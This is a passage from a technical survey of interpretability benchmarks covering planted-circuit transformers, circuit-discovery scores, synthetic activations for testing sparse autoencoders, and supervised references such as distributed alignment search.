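$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}}=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\bigl(y_b,\;N_{U\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr)$$

*U* is a component outside the circuit and *y<sub>b</sub>* is the correct output for the base, so swapping *U* should not change the output. In the example, swapping the leftover component gives 1 + 10 + 2 = 13 instead of 5, so the loss penalizes the network. A third term, Loss(*y<sub>b</sub>*, *N*(*b*)), penalizes wrong answers when nothing is swapped. An outside component can still add a constant to the output, because the constant is the same for the base and the source.

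### Scores with a fixed top and bottom

Once the true connections are known, researchers can score a discovery method by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the connections it returns that belong to the circuit, and recall is the share of the circuit's connections that it returns. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance across all score cut-offs. It is the probability that the method scores a randomly chosen connection from the circuit higher than a randomly chosen one outside it.

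Suppose a method gives two planted connections scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and gives three others 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a planted connection with one of the others, and the planted connection scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. If the method returns only its top two connections, precision and recall are both 0.5.

All three measures have a best value of 1 on every network. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, and its expected precision equals the circuit's share of all connections. Neither the random baseline nor the best value requires a search, unlike the limits for AOPC or CMD. If AUROC is rescaled so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, an AUROC of 0.81 becomes (0.81 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.62.

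### Does the network use the planted circuit?

InterpBench contains 86 small transformers, almost all trained to follow compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and 59 came from an existing collection. One network performs the Mary-and-John task with a simplified version of the published circuit. The networks have up to four attention heads per layer, so some heads are outside the circuit and a discovery method has to rule them out.

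Gupta and colleagues checked 16 of the program-based networks in detail by swapping one component at a time and counting how often the output changed. In 11 of them, swapping any planted component changed every output. Swapping a component outside the circuit changed at most 9% of outputs, and at most 1% in all but two networks. In networks trained without the strictness loss, some outside components had large effects. One planted component, in a network that copies its input, had an effect of 0.00, so a planted circuit can contain a component that does nothing.

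The results are less reassuring when everything outside the circuit is ablated at once. When average values were used as replacements, the planted circuits for 14 classification tasks kept between 63% and 100% accuracy, and only two reached 100%. For the task of computing the fraction of x's, the circuit scored 0% when answers had to be within 0.05 of the original to count as correct. It still scored only 84% with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a number between 0 and 1.

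Gupta and colleagues suggest that replacing so many values at once produces activations unlike any the network normally has. Training may also contribute, because in these 16 networks it swapped only one outside component at a time, and effects too small to matter individually can add up. Whatever the cause, the planted circuit does not always have the highest faithfulness score. In the fraction network, a circuit that also included some outside components would probably score higher, even though the program does not need them.

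*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) found further problems. Of the 84 program-based networks it considered, 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others, so an average over the whole benchmark would count a few circuits many times. One released network was defective. When the study used Strict IIT to plant 30 more programs, only eight produced a usable network. Benchmarks of this kind may therefore overrepresent mechanisms that are easy to plant.

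### Which methods find the circuit

Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods by AUROC on the 16 networks. ACDC, the greedy search, did best, but its lead over edge attribution patching with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. Subnetwork probing learns a mask that removes as much of the network as possible while preserving its behaviour. It ranked third when it masked connections and fourth when it masked whole components. Plain edge attribution patching came last. An earlier comparison, based mostly on circuits researchers had found by hand, had not shown whether ACDC or subnetwork probing was better.

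*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reran these methods on 16 networks with no duplicate circuits. The table shows the median AUROC, and the median precision and recall when a method can return at most as many connections as the true circuit has. It also shows the average CMD, for which lower is better.

| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.979 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.043 |
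| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.975 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.054 |
| Edge attribution patching | 0.960 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.168 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 0.855 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.047 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 0.848 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.138 |

Plain edge attribution patching is no longer last, so the ranking depends on the choice of networks. It also depends on which cut-offs the AUROC uses. These values use every possible cut-off, but with only the ten circuit sizes from MIB, the version with integrated gradients comes first.

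A method can have a high AUROC and still find a mediocre circuit. ACDC's AUROC of 0.979 is 96% of the way from chance to perfect, yet ACDC found only 56% of the true connections. The median circuit contains 5.7% of a network's connections, so a method can rank the true connections above most of the others and still put many wrong ones at the top. ACDC's normalized precision is about 0.69, with 0.057 as the score for random selection.

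The table also compares CMD with recovery of the planted circuit. Subnetwork probing for connections has a much better CMD than plain edge attribution patching but is worse at finding the planted connections. Both scores come from the same networks, so the disagreement cannot be due to differences between planted and natural models. Subnetwork probing optimizes for preserved behaviour, and a set of connections can preserve behaviour without being the planted circuit.

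### MIB's planted network

Mueller and colleagues trained one network themselves, using Strict IIT, for the Mary-and-John task. The next table shows its AUROC alongside CMD on the same task in two natural models.

| Method | AUROC, planted | CMD, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients (activations) | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
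| Edge attribution patching, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, altered prompts | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution patching, integrated gradients (inputs) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Node attribution patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
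| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

The two kinds of score agree only partly. Without the random baseline, Kendall's rank correlation between the AUROC and CMD rankings is about 0.45 for Qwen and 0 for GPT-2. Exact edge patching causes much of the disagreement on GPT-2, and excluding it raises the correlation to about 0.3.

Some of the rest may come from the ablation. CMD tests every circuit with altered prompts, which favours methods that also use altered prompts to find the circuit. AUROC needs no ablation for scoring, and by that measure the versions with average values and optimal ablation do slightly better than the one with altered prompts. However, a lead of 0.05 on a single network is weak evidence.

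The random score of 0.44 is probably noise. If a circuit has 20 connections in a much larger network, the AUROC of a random ranking has a standard deviation of about 0.065. Exact edge patching's score of 0.28 would be more than three standard deviations below chance, so the method seems to systematically rank planted connections below the others.

The two reasons that Mueller and colleagues suggest for this method's uneven results, fewer examples and separate measurement of each connection, do not fully explain a score below chance. Too few examples would add noise and pull the AUROC towards 0.5. Separate measurement misses what *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* calls the interaction between two connections, which is their joint effect minus the sum of their separate effects. Two connections that can replace each other would therefore both look irrelevant, but they would only tie with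 connections that really are. To fall well below 0.5, planted connections must score lower than outside ones. There are at least two ways this could happen, though nobody appears to have tested them on this network:

- **Negative effects.** If the ranking keeps the sign, planted connections that lower the task score come last. With effects of 0.6, −0.3 and −0.2 for three planted connections and 0 for two others, the AUROC is 0.33. Ranking by absolute size would give 1.
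- **Cancelling signals.** Strict IIT swaps a component's whole output. If one later component adds an outside signal and another subtracts it, the full swap changes nothing, but patching either connection alone has a large effect.

Plain edge attribution patching scores 0.73, which is also puzzling because it only approximates the effects that exact patching measures. ACDC also patches one connection at a time, but it keeps its earlier removals in place, and it did well on InterpBench. The 0.28 score therefore reflects one way of using exact effects on one network, and does not show that exact interventions are generally worse than guessing.

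### How realistic are planted networks?

Networks trained with Strict IIT are in some respects much closer to ordinary networks than compiled networks are. For the fraction program, Gupta and colleagues compared the distribution of weights in each type of network with that of a normally trained one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the Strict IIT network. They also ablated the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds and measured accuracy. The correlation with the accuracy of normally trained networks, averaged over five tasks, was 0.80 for Strict IIT networks and 0.57 for compiled ones.

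Unlike language models, each of these networks has a single task and few features, and the program-based ones lack the normalization layers of typical transformers. Their computation is also unusually concentrated. In InterpBench's Mary-and-John network, swapping the median planted component changes the answer 99% of the time. In GPT-2's published circuit, the median is 1.4%, excluding the first MLP layer, which changes nearly every answer when swapped. Gupta and colleagues suggest that GPT-2's circuit may be more spread out or more redundant.

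The networks with planted circuits may also lack components that hurt performance, such as GPT-2's negative name movers. In the rerun of InterpBench's methods, each method's average CPR and CMD add up to 0.999, which means that circuits almost never outperformed the full network. On GPT-2, by contrast, CPR reached 2.30. Another possible explanation is that the performance measure doesn't allow scores above the full network's.

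Makou and colleagues mention the concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. Lindner and colleagues call tests on compiled models a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that fails on such simple networks will not be faithful on large ones. That argument is plausible but not certain, because planting a circuit can create its own difficulties. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in their networks, possibly because they had trained the networks until every swap gave the right result. Small gradients could hurt gradient-based methods that work well elsewhere. Exact edge patching also fails on MIB's planted network but has the best CMD of any method on GPT-2.

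### Could there be a second circuit?

Strict IIT makes an independent second circuit unlikely. If another route computed the answer from the original input, it would conflict with the planted circuit whenever a planted component received a value from the source input, and the output would not reliably follow the program. In the 16 main networks, the output followed the program on every validation example.

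A dormant backup is harder to exclude. Two components outside the circuit could each stay inactive while the other works, so swapping one at a time would never reveal them. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained their 69 later networks differently. They give each outside component a 50% chance of being swapped and swap all the selected ones together, so training often swaps both members of such a pair at once.

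The planted circuit is also unique only at the level of detail that the training controls. An attention head reads from earlier components through three inputs. The query and key determine which positions it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Strict IIT fixes what the whole head must represent but not which input carries the information. InterpBench therefore merges the three inputs before scoring, so a method gets the same credit whichever one it finds.

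## Synthetic activations with known features and the score of a perfect dictionary

Networks with planted circuits are of little use for testing sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn a dictionary of features rather than a set of connections. Because the true features of a language model are unknown, researchers score SAEs on proxies, such as how well one latent identifies a topic, and assume that a better dictionary scores higher. They can check this assumption on synthetic activations, which they make by adding up feature directions they choose.

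### How SynthSAEBench makes an activation

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, describe a synthetic model with 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. Because there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, which researchers call superposition. On average, a feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its closest neighbour.

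The most common feature is active in about 40% of activations and the rarest in about 0.05%. Of the 16,384 features, 10,880 belong to 128 family trees with four levels, in which every feature above the bottom level has four children. A child can be active only if its parent is, and two children of the same parent are never active together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

The program draws each activation in four steps.

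1. It draws a random number for every feature, with slight correlations between features, and switches on those whose number exceeds a threshold. Common features have a low threshold.
2. It gives each active feature a strength, typically around 4 or 5.
3. It switches off features whose parent is off and, where several siblings are on, keeps one at random. It then scales each child's strength by how strong its parent is compared with the parent's average.
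4. It multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, plus a constant offset.

$$a=\sum_{i} c_i\,d_i+b$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $c_i$ is its strength (zero if it is off) and *b* is the offset. Suppose "animal" has an average strength of 5 and gets 6 this time, while "dog" gets 4. If the random choice keeps "dog" and drops "bird", the strength of "dog" is scaled by the ratio of "animal" to its average, giving 4 × 6/5 = 4.8. The activation then contains 6 times the "animal" direction and 4.8 times the "dog" direction, along with about 30 other features, and the SAE receives only the sum.

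### Two scores for recovering the true features

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether the SAE has found the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs so that their total similarity is as high as possible, and averages the cosine similarities:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)\ \text{paired}}\bigl|w_j\cdot d_i\bigr|$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent *j* and *n* is the number of pairs. A perfect dictionary scores 1. A random one should score about 0.15 rather than 0, because with so many features, some feature is always fairly close by chance.

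The F1 score measures how well a latent's activity matches the presence of its feature. Suppose a latent is active on 100 inputs, 80 of which contain its feature, and inactive on another 40 inputs that also contain it. Precision is 80/100 and recall is 80/120. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.80 × 0.67 / (0.80 + 0.67) = 0.73. The benchmark averages F1 over all latents.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because SAEs for language models probably also have fewer latents than the model has features. The Matryoshka design did best, with an F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78, although its reconstructions were poor. Matching Pursuit, which selects latents one at a time by how well each fits what is still unexplained, had the best reconstructions but poor MCC and F1. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its reconstructions improved while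 its MCC and F1 got worse. They conclude that it exploits accidental overlaps between directions.

### Where is the ceiling?

A dictionary containing true features scores 1 on both measures, but the best score a trained SAE could reach is harder to determine. For F1, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared the SAEs with logistic regression probes trained on the true labels, which reached an F1 of 0.974. The 2026 post *Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* calls this score the ceiling and describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, matched it by running its own experiments on the benchmark. Claude raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 and MCC from 0.78 to 0.84. A commenter then reported an F1 of 0.989 from a method that drops any active latent whose removal would not hurt the reconstruction.

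The probes are therefore not the ceiling. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) considers methods that, like a probe, compute one weighted sum of the activation for each feature. It proves that, in a simplified model with independent features, no such method can give the exact probability that a feature is active if its direction partly overlaps with another's. The evidence for one feature depends on which others are present, so a method that considers them together can do better.

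The post reports a more informative reference for MCC, from a decoder with 4,096 latents that was given the features' true strengths and had to learn only their directions. It reached an MCC of about 0.87. A small example, not from the post, shows why the score can be below 1 even with the true strengths. Suppose the dictionary has room for "animal" but not for "dog", and half of all animals are dogs. Both features have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular. If the latent has the true "animal" direction, the average squared error on animals is 0.5. Adding half of the "dog" direction lowers the error to 0.25, but it also lowers the latent's similarity to the true direction to 1/√1.25, or about 0.89.

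With a random floor of 0.15, the Matryoshka SAE's MCC of 0.78 normalizes to 0.74 if the ceiling is 1, and to 0.88 if the ceiling is 0.87. The lower value shows how close the SAE is to the true features, and the higher one shows how well it did for a small dictionary trained to reconstruct its input.

### A perfect dictionary takes the standard tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) used the synthetic model to audit SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE metrics. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, five designs at seven levels of sparsity, and added three degraded ones with random or shuffled weights. He also built an oracle that has the 4,096 most common true features as its directions and returns their exact strengths.

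Three SAEBench metrics work without text or a language model, so Chanin could recreate them for synthetic activations:

- **Sparse probing** works as it does on a language model, except that the concept to detect is a true feature or a combination of two or three.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts from a biased probe. If all the doctors in its training texts are men, a probe for doctors may rely on gender. The metric ablates the latents most associated with gender and measures how much of the gap to an unbiased probe's accuracy this closes.
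- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a probe for each of four related classes, such as professions. It ablates the latents that matter most to one probe and compares the damage to that probe with the damage to the other three.

The table shows how well each metric's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs agrees with their ranking by MCC and F1. A Spearman correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

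| Metric | Latents used | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combinations | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 100 | −0.15 | −0.34 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |

At its usual setting of ten latents, TPP has almost no relation to MCC. It even correlates better with MCC on features too rare to be in the dictionary, where the correlation is 0.42.

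When SCR ablates ten latents, the perfect oracle scores lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though better SAEs tend to score higher. This may be because the oracle needs only one or two latents to represent the unwanted concept, though the audit does not test this explanation. Ablating ten would then also remove features that have little to do with the concept, and ablating 500 would remove many more. An SAE that spreads the concept over ten latents would lose fewer unrelated features.

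### When a ceiling is usable

Researchers can use the oracle to test any metric, because the true explanation should get the highest score. If it doesn't, they should not use the metric's ceiling to normalize scores. If the oracle's SCR score were the ceiling, 11 flawed dictionaries would score above 1. If the ceiling were instead the highest score any SAE reached, the true features would score below 1, and an SAE could get closer to 1 by matching them less closely.

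Reconstruction error fails the same test when the dictionary is too small. In the "animal" example, the wrong direction halves the error. The decoder that learned from the true strengths also moved away from the true directions, presumably because this reduced its error.

A metric can have a valid ceiling and still be uninformative near it. With 16 latents, sparse probing for single features had an accuracy above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. If guessing (0.50) is the floor for probing, these SAEs have normalized probing scores of at least 0.98, whereas their normalized MCC, with a floor of 0.15, is between 0.48 and 0.75. Probing accuracy has saturated, so it can't show how much these SAEs could still improve.

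As a separate check of the floor, Chanin damaged a published SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways and ran the real SAEBench tests on both versions. One version keeps the encoder but shuffles the decoder's directions among the latents. The other has random weights and the same average number of active latents.

| Metric | Published SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
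| Interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Causal editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, ten latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling the decoder ruins the dictionary but leaves the probing and interpretability scores unchanged, which supports the objection to baselines with a frozen decoder and a trained encoder. SCR falls to zero for both damaged versions, so it has a sensible floor even though its ceiling is unusable. If we assume a ceiling of 1 for probing, using the random SAE's 0.744 as the floor instead of 0.50 lowers the published SAE's normalized score from 0.72 to 0.45.

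### The smallest difference that means anything

Scores also vary between runs of the same test on the same SAE, because the tests involve random choices such as which texts to use. Chanin ran each test five times on one SAE and calculated how far apart two single scores must be to count as different at the 95% level. This gap is about 3.93 times the standard deviation of the five runs.

| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
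|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing on 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, five latents | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing on 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, ten latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with ten latents, the same formula gives 0.039, more than the average score of 0.025. Using more datasets makes probing much more precise, and Chanin considers the 113-dataset version the most reliable metric he tested.

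These limits cover only the noise in the test. Training adds more noise, because two SAEs with identical settings but different random starting values get different scores. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores differed reliably between the variants, and four of these were basic measures such as reconstruction error. For nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, a different variant scored best in each round of training. In longer training runs with a more varied set of four SAEs, SCR and TPP scores with 500 latents got worse as training continued.

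Reconstruction error was the most consistent measure in these comparisons, ranking the variants in the same order every time. But Matching Pursuit shows that a method can reconstruct activations well while recovering features poorly, so a very repeatable metric can still measure the wrong thing.

### Do synthetic activations resemble real ones?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the overall size of their activations to that of a small Pythia model. They also report that their benchmark reproduces several findings from language models: Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstructions, Matching Pursuit does poorly on probing despite good reconstructions, supervised probes beat SAEs, and JumpReLU and BatchTopK perform about equally well. This is evidence that the benchmark resembles language models, but models with quite different features could produce the same broad patterns.

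The benchmark assumes that every feature is a single direction, which may not hold for all concepts. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the researchers had to guess these settings. They describe the benchmark as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails under ideal conditions is unlikely to succeed on a real model. This reasoning supports using the benchmark to rule out designs, but not to predict which will do best on a language model.

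The ranking of designs depends on the settings. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of each feature vary much more, the standard SAE, usually one of the weaker designs, had the highest MCC. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses different synthetic data with 12,000 known features. In one setting, the standard ReLU design has an MCC of 0.55, while TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka score 0.03 to 0.05. BatchTopK and Matryoshka also recovered few features in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic test.

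How reliable a metric looks can also depend on the synthetic model. Chanin repeated his tests on three variants of the model, with five new SAEs for each. At SCR's usual setting, its correlation with MCC was 0.90 when feature strengths varied more and −0.10 when features were active more often. Five SAEs are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, but a metric that works on only some plausible synthetic models is hard to trust on a real model, whose features are unknown.

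One could also check the resemblance directly by testing how synthetic activations affect a language model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) does this by shifting real activations towards synthetic ones built from SAE latents, some chosen at random and others chosen to copy the geometry of real activations. SynthSAEBench's activations do not belong to any language model, so they cannot be tested this way. For the same reason, Chanin could not test causal editing against the true features.

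Evidence on whether improvements carry over to language models is mixed. The Claude post suggests that some of Claude's gains are specific to the one synthetic model it practised on. One of Claude's main changes, an encoder that refines its estimate in several passes, seemed to break on language models at its original setting. By contrast, Vafaii and colleagues' BeFOND, which also works out the active features in several steps, recovered more features on SynthSAEBench and beat every SAE they compared it with on sparse probing and causal editing in Gemma-2-2B. Its largest dictionary matched published SAEs on probing after about 6 million training tokens, compared with their 8 billion.

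### Board games as a reference

Another option is to train a real network on a task for which researchers can name many of the likely features. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied two small language models, one trained on chess games and one on Othello games. The models received only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that researchers can read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations.

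The researchers listed every property of the form "there is a knight on f3", which gives 768 for chess and 128 for Othello, and defined two scores. Coverage is the F1 score of the latent that best detects each property, averaged over all properties. Board reconstruction first finds latents that are right at least 95% of the time about some property, then uses them together to predict the whole board in new games. The researchers used SAEs trained on a network with random weights as a floor, and linear probes trained on the true positions as an upper reference. The normalized scores in the last column are not in the paper.

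| Game and score | SAE, random network | SAE, trained network | Linear probe | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.43 |
| Chess, reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Othello, coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Othello, reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |

The SAEs thus contain most of the information about the board, but usually not as one latent per piece and square. Latents for common arrangements of several pieces would explain this. For example, a latent for an arrangement that includes a knight on f3 is nearly always right about the knight when it is active, which helps reconstruction, but it misses every other position with a knight on f3, which lowers coverage. Whether low coverage is a fault depends on whether the network itself represents single squares or arrangements. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their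 list of properties reflects their own ideas about the game.

The trained and random networks score far apart on these measures, whereas automatic descriptions of latents had barely separated them in large language models. The new scores also showed an advantage of larger dictionaries that reconstruction and sparsity had not shown. But board-game models may be a poor guide to language models. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that far more dictionary features are active at once in an Othello model than in language models. In some late layers, the number was close to 128, the full dimension of the model's activations.

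### Supervised dictionaries in GPT-2

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference for an actual language model, GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task. They described each prompt by three attributes: the name the model should give (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they computed a feature direction by averaging the activations of all prompts with that value and subtracting the overall average:

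$$u_{\text{Mary}}=\text{average activation when the answer is Mary}-\text{overall average}$$

To change the answer from Mary to Anna, one subtracts $u_{\text{Mary}}$ from the activation and adds $u_{\text{Anna}}$. Makelov and colleagues compared such edits with inserting the activation from a prompt that contains the other name. The model gave the same answer under both interventions in more than 80% of cases for every attribute and every part of the circuit they tested. For the repeated name, this is weaker evidence that the edits work, because the answers often agreed without any edit.

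SAEs did worse than the supervised reference, even though Makelov and colleagues let them use any latents that worked, whatever their meaning. A greedy search picked which latents to remove and add for each prompt. With up to six latents, SAEs trained only on prompts from this task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer. SAEs trained on general web text often needed 32 or more to have a clear effect, and did about as well as task-trained SAEs whose decoder directions were random and frozen. Makelov and colleagues did not tune their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might come closer to the reference.

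The reference also helped explain a failure. In one attention head, both names affect the answer, but the SAEs found latents for individual answer names and hardly any for repeated names. The supervised features for the answer were slightly larger than those for the repeated name. When the researchers shrank them, the SAEs found latents for more of the repeated names.

Another failure seems to come from the training objective. The order of the names has only two values, but the SAEs often split it into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. Makelov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial activations from two clusters. An SAE with enough randomly placed latents had a lower training loss than the ideal SAE with one latent per cluster. As with SCR, the intended explanation therefore does not get the best score.

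The supervised dictionary may not be the best possible one. It depends on the three attributes the researchers chose, and they accept that quite different attributes might fit the model's computation equally well. Its features work for editing this behaviour, but an SAE that divides the same information differently is not necessarily wrong.

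## References built with supervision: trained alignments, surrogates and human-written labels

Makelov and colleagues judged SAEs in GPT-2 against a second dictionary, which they built using labels for the names in each prompt. That dictionary is a supervised oracle. Researchers give a method labels, or the algorithm they think the model follows, and use its score to estimate how well methods without this help could do. The estimate can be too low if the oracle is based on the wrong algorithm and a good explanation exists, or too high if the oracle is flexible enough to score well on a model that doesn't use the algorithm.

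### Swapping the carried digit

The second track of the MIB benchmark tests whether a method can find where a language model stores one variable of an algorithm. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues start from the algorithm taught in schools, which adds the ones digits, carries a 1 if their sum is 10 or more, and then adds the tens digits and the carry. In 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. If the algorithm runs on 17 + 25 but uses the carry from 30 + 47, it outputs 32.

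The researchers then make the same swap in the language model. The model reads "17 + 25" while the features that supposedly hold the carry take the values they have on "30 + 47". The swap succeeds if the model also answers 32. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs on which the algorithm and the model give the same output after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\mathbf{1}\bigl[H_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=N_{\Pi(V)\leftarrow s}(b)\bigr]$$

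*D* is the set of pairs of a base input *b* and a source input *s*, and Π(*V*) is the set of features assigned to the variable *V*. The other symbols mean the same as in interchange intervention training, which uses this swap to train the network. Here the network stays fixed and only the choice of features can change.

The result depends on the pairs. If the base is 17 + 75 and the source is 11 + 71, the two differ only in the ones digits and the carry. Swapping the carry changes the answer from 92 to 82. But the source's answer is also 82, so copying its tens digit gives the same result, and a method that has found this digit instead of the carry passes the test. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, swapping the carry should give 32, but copying the tens digit gives 72, so the method fails. In Llama-3.1, Mueller and colleagues seemed to find the carry in the middle layers when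 the pairs differed only in the carry, but failed completely with random pairs, so they had probably found the tens digit of the answer.

### Which method can serve as the ceiling?

MIB compares several ways of choosing the features. The simplest is to swap the full hidden vector. Masking learns which features to swap from among the vector's own dimensions (neurons), its principal components or the latents of an SAE. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns new directions in the vector, trained so that the model's answers after each swap match the algorithm's. Masking also uses the algorithm for training, but only DAS uses it to build the features themselves.

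The table shows IIA in percent for Gemma-2, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. For the science questions, the hypothesized algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then retrieves its letter. For the cities, a swap should change one attribute, such as the continent, and leave the others unchanged.

| Method | Answer position | Answer letter | City's continent | City's country | Carry |
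|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 (88) | 88 (94) | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 31 (35) |
| Mask on neurons | 63 (80) | 82 (99) | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 33 (43) |
| Mask on principal components | 64 (81) | 78 (98) | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 32 (44) |
| Mask on SAE latents | 54 (70) | 70 (89) | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 32 (44) |
| Full vector | 43 (74) | 63 (100) | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 29 (35) |

DAS has the highest average for every variable except the carry, and Mueller and colleagues call it a "skyline" for unsupervised methods. If we take DAS's average as the ceiling and the full vector's as the floor, the SAE's normalized score is 0.33 for the answer position and 0 for the country. Plain neurons, which use no dictionary, score higher on both variables, at 0.61 and 0.50.

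DAS is not an upper bound, however. In its best layer, it scores 94% on the answer letter, while swapping the full vector scores 100%. The full swap is guaranteed to reach 100% in the last layer, because the model computes its answer from that layer's vector at the last word. No method can score higher, but this shows only that the answer is somewhere in the vector. The full vector's score is therefore more useful as the score of an explanation that selects nothing.

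The masks beat DAS on the carry, but the scores are so low that this probably means little. An intervention with no effect would score about 25%, because a correct swap always changes the answer in half of the test pairs and does so about half the time in the rest. A mask can also beat DAS because it can select any number of neurons, while Mueller and colleagues fixed the size of DAS's subspace in advance, at 16 directions for the carry. They also didn't search the training settings exhaustively. For both reasons, the DAS score may underestimate what linear features can reach.

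DAS may also set too high a ceiling for a particular SAE, because it can use any direction, while a mask on an SAE has to combine latents already in the dictionary. The gap between their scores doesn't show whether the dictionary lacks the right features or the mask selected the wrong ones.

### An alignment flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Gemma's low scores on the carry could mean that the model has no such variable, or that it stores the carry in a form that linear directions cannot isolate. Mueller and colleagues hope that more complex feature spaces will score better, but sufficiently complex ones nearly always do, so a better score might not show which explanation is right.

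Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, study alignment maps, which are reversible functions that turn a hidden vector into a new set of variables. They swap some of these variables and convert the result back into a hidden vector. DAS uses a linear map, but Sutter and colleagues prove that if any reversible map is allowed, every algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with every network that solves it. The proof assumes that different inputs always give different hidden vectors, that every answer is reachable from some vector in each layer, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's order of steps. It also assumes that the set of inputs is countable, which is true for text.

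This is possible, roughly, because the map can split each hidden vector into two codes, one labelled "carry" and one labelled "everything else", and let each code identify the whole input. After a swap, the codes come from two different inputs, which never happens in normal operation. The map can send this combination to any unused hidden vector, including one from which the network answers 32. The map then supplies the right answer, so the network does not need to compute a carry.

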